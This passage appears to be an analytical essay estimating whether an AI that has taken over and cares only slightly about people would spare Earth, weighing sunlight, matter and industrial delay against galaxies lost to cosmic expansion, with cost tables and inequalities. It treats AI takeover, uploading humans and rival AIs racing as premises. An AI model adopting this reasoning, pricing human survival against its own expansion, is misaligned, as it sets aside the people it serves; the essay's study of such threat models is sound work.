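An AI could spare Earth's sunlight, its habitable surface or its whole mass, and would give up very different amounts of resources for each. People could survive even if it spared none of them. Redwood Research's notes include the possibility that an AI that cares slightly about people boils the oceans but keeps people in a shelter, or scans their brains and runs them as software. Greenblatt suggests that the software option might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

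If the AI let Earth keep its sunlight, it would give up between one part in 2.2 billion and one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, depending on how much of the extra light it recovered. The swarm could make up for a year's loss by running for another 14 milliseconds at the low end of that range, or about seven minutes at the high end.

Sparing Earth would be a serious loss for an AI confined to the Solar System, but not for one that could reach other stars. The confined AI would give up half the inner planets' rocky matter and, if it used the rock for radiators, about 16% of its computing power.

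Keeping Earth's surface habitable would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to limit its industry on Earth. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought it would be only hours or days if progress were as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Whether these guesses are reasonable depends on how quickly industry could grow in space. An AI that kept within the 1% heat budget would have to stop growing on Earth at that point. Without the limit, it could grow a hundred times larger before its waste heat matched the sunlight the planet absorbs, which would take 6.6 doublings. If it had to make those doublings in space instead, the delay would be roughly

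6.6 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

If industry doubled every year on Earth and every two years in space, the delay would be 6.6 years. If it doubled every three weeks on Earth and every six weeks in space, the delay would be 20 weeks. If it grew as fast in space as on Earth, there would be almost no delay. Greenblatt's upper estimate of a year is therefore plausible if industry grows very fast, but with slower growth the delay could be several years.

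### What a year's delay costs

An AI that waited a year would permanently lose about one five-billionth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, according to Ord (2020) in *The Precipice*. This figure follows from a limit that Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but the accelerating expansion of space puts everything beyond that out of reach.

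Each year of waiting brings the edge of this region about one light-year closer, measured in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

3 / 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Slower probes would reach a smaller region but lose about the same share of it each year.

The loss sounds much worse in absolute terms. At the average density of stars in the universe, the region contains about 2 × 10²⁰ times the Sun's mass in stars, so the yearly loss is roughly 35 billion Suns, or more than a thousand every second. Bostrom (2003) cites an estimate that each century of delay in colonising our local group of galaxy clusters means losing at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives. That assumes people could make good use of all the energy now going to waste.

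Ord argues that the share matters more than the total, and that the share is too small to justify a rush into space. The same reasoning applies to an AI that cares slightly about people. A completely indifferent AI would have no reason to accept even a second's delay.

Earth's own matter is worth very little on this scale. If there were only one Earth mass of rock for every solar mass of stars, Earth would be one part in 2 × 10²⁰ of the rock within reach, the same share the AI would lose by waiting about a thousandth of a second.

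### Comparing the value of Earth with the cost of waiting

Let w be the value of a habitable Earth to the AI, as a share of the value it places on everything it could reach. This can include both its own concern for people and anything it expects others to pay. If sparing Earth delays its expansion by t years, the AI should spare Earth when

w > 3t / 16.5 billion + p,

where p is the price of the light and matter it gives up permanently. On this scale p is less than 10⁻²⁰, so only the delay matters. A one-year delay is worth accepting if w is more than 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a ten-year delay if w is more than 1.8 × 10⁻⁹.

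If w is a trillionth, the AI should accept a delay of only two days. A billionth would justify five and a half years, and a millionth about 5,500 years. So an AI that gave people only a trillionth of its concern might keep them alive as software, but it would be unlikely to protect the oceans and forests. Christiano claims that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. If AIs turned out to be similar, they would care far more than is needed to spare Earth.

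The value of w depends entirely on the AI's goals and on who might pay it. The other side of the inequality depends more on physics. Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry, and its need for cooling from the laws of heat. The yearly loss of galaxies is less certain, because it assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. Ord accepts this as the standard view but notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. Without continued acceleration, there might be no limit on which galaxies can be reached.

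Even the loss from delay depends partly on the AI's goals, because the formula assumes that the AI values distant resources as much as nearby ones and doesn't mind waiting billions of years to use them. The table shows how the loss changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Cost of one year's delay | Cost of ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only loses galaxies | 0.00000002% | 0.0000002% |
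| It also values reaching each galaxy sooner | 0.00000002% | 0.0000002% |
| Alien civilisations are expanding from a billion light-years away | 0.0000003% | 0.000003% |
| It values the future 1% less for each year it has to wait | 1% | 9.5% |
| An equally large rival AI doubles its industry every year | 33% | 99.8% |

The third row assumes that both civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. The last row assumes that the AI stops growing during the delay while its rival continues, and that the two then divide everything in proportion to their sizes.

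An impatient AI would need to value Earth about 50 million times as much as a patient one would to accept the same one-year delay. But Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that impatient AIs would also gain less from taking over, especially if the takeover was slow, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

Competition could endanger Earth more than impatience. If two rival AIs both cared slightly about people, each could still refuse to slow down for fear of losing almost everything to the other. They would have to agree to spare Earth, and each would need a way to check that the other kept the agreement.
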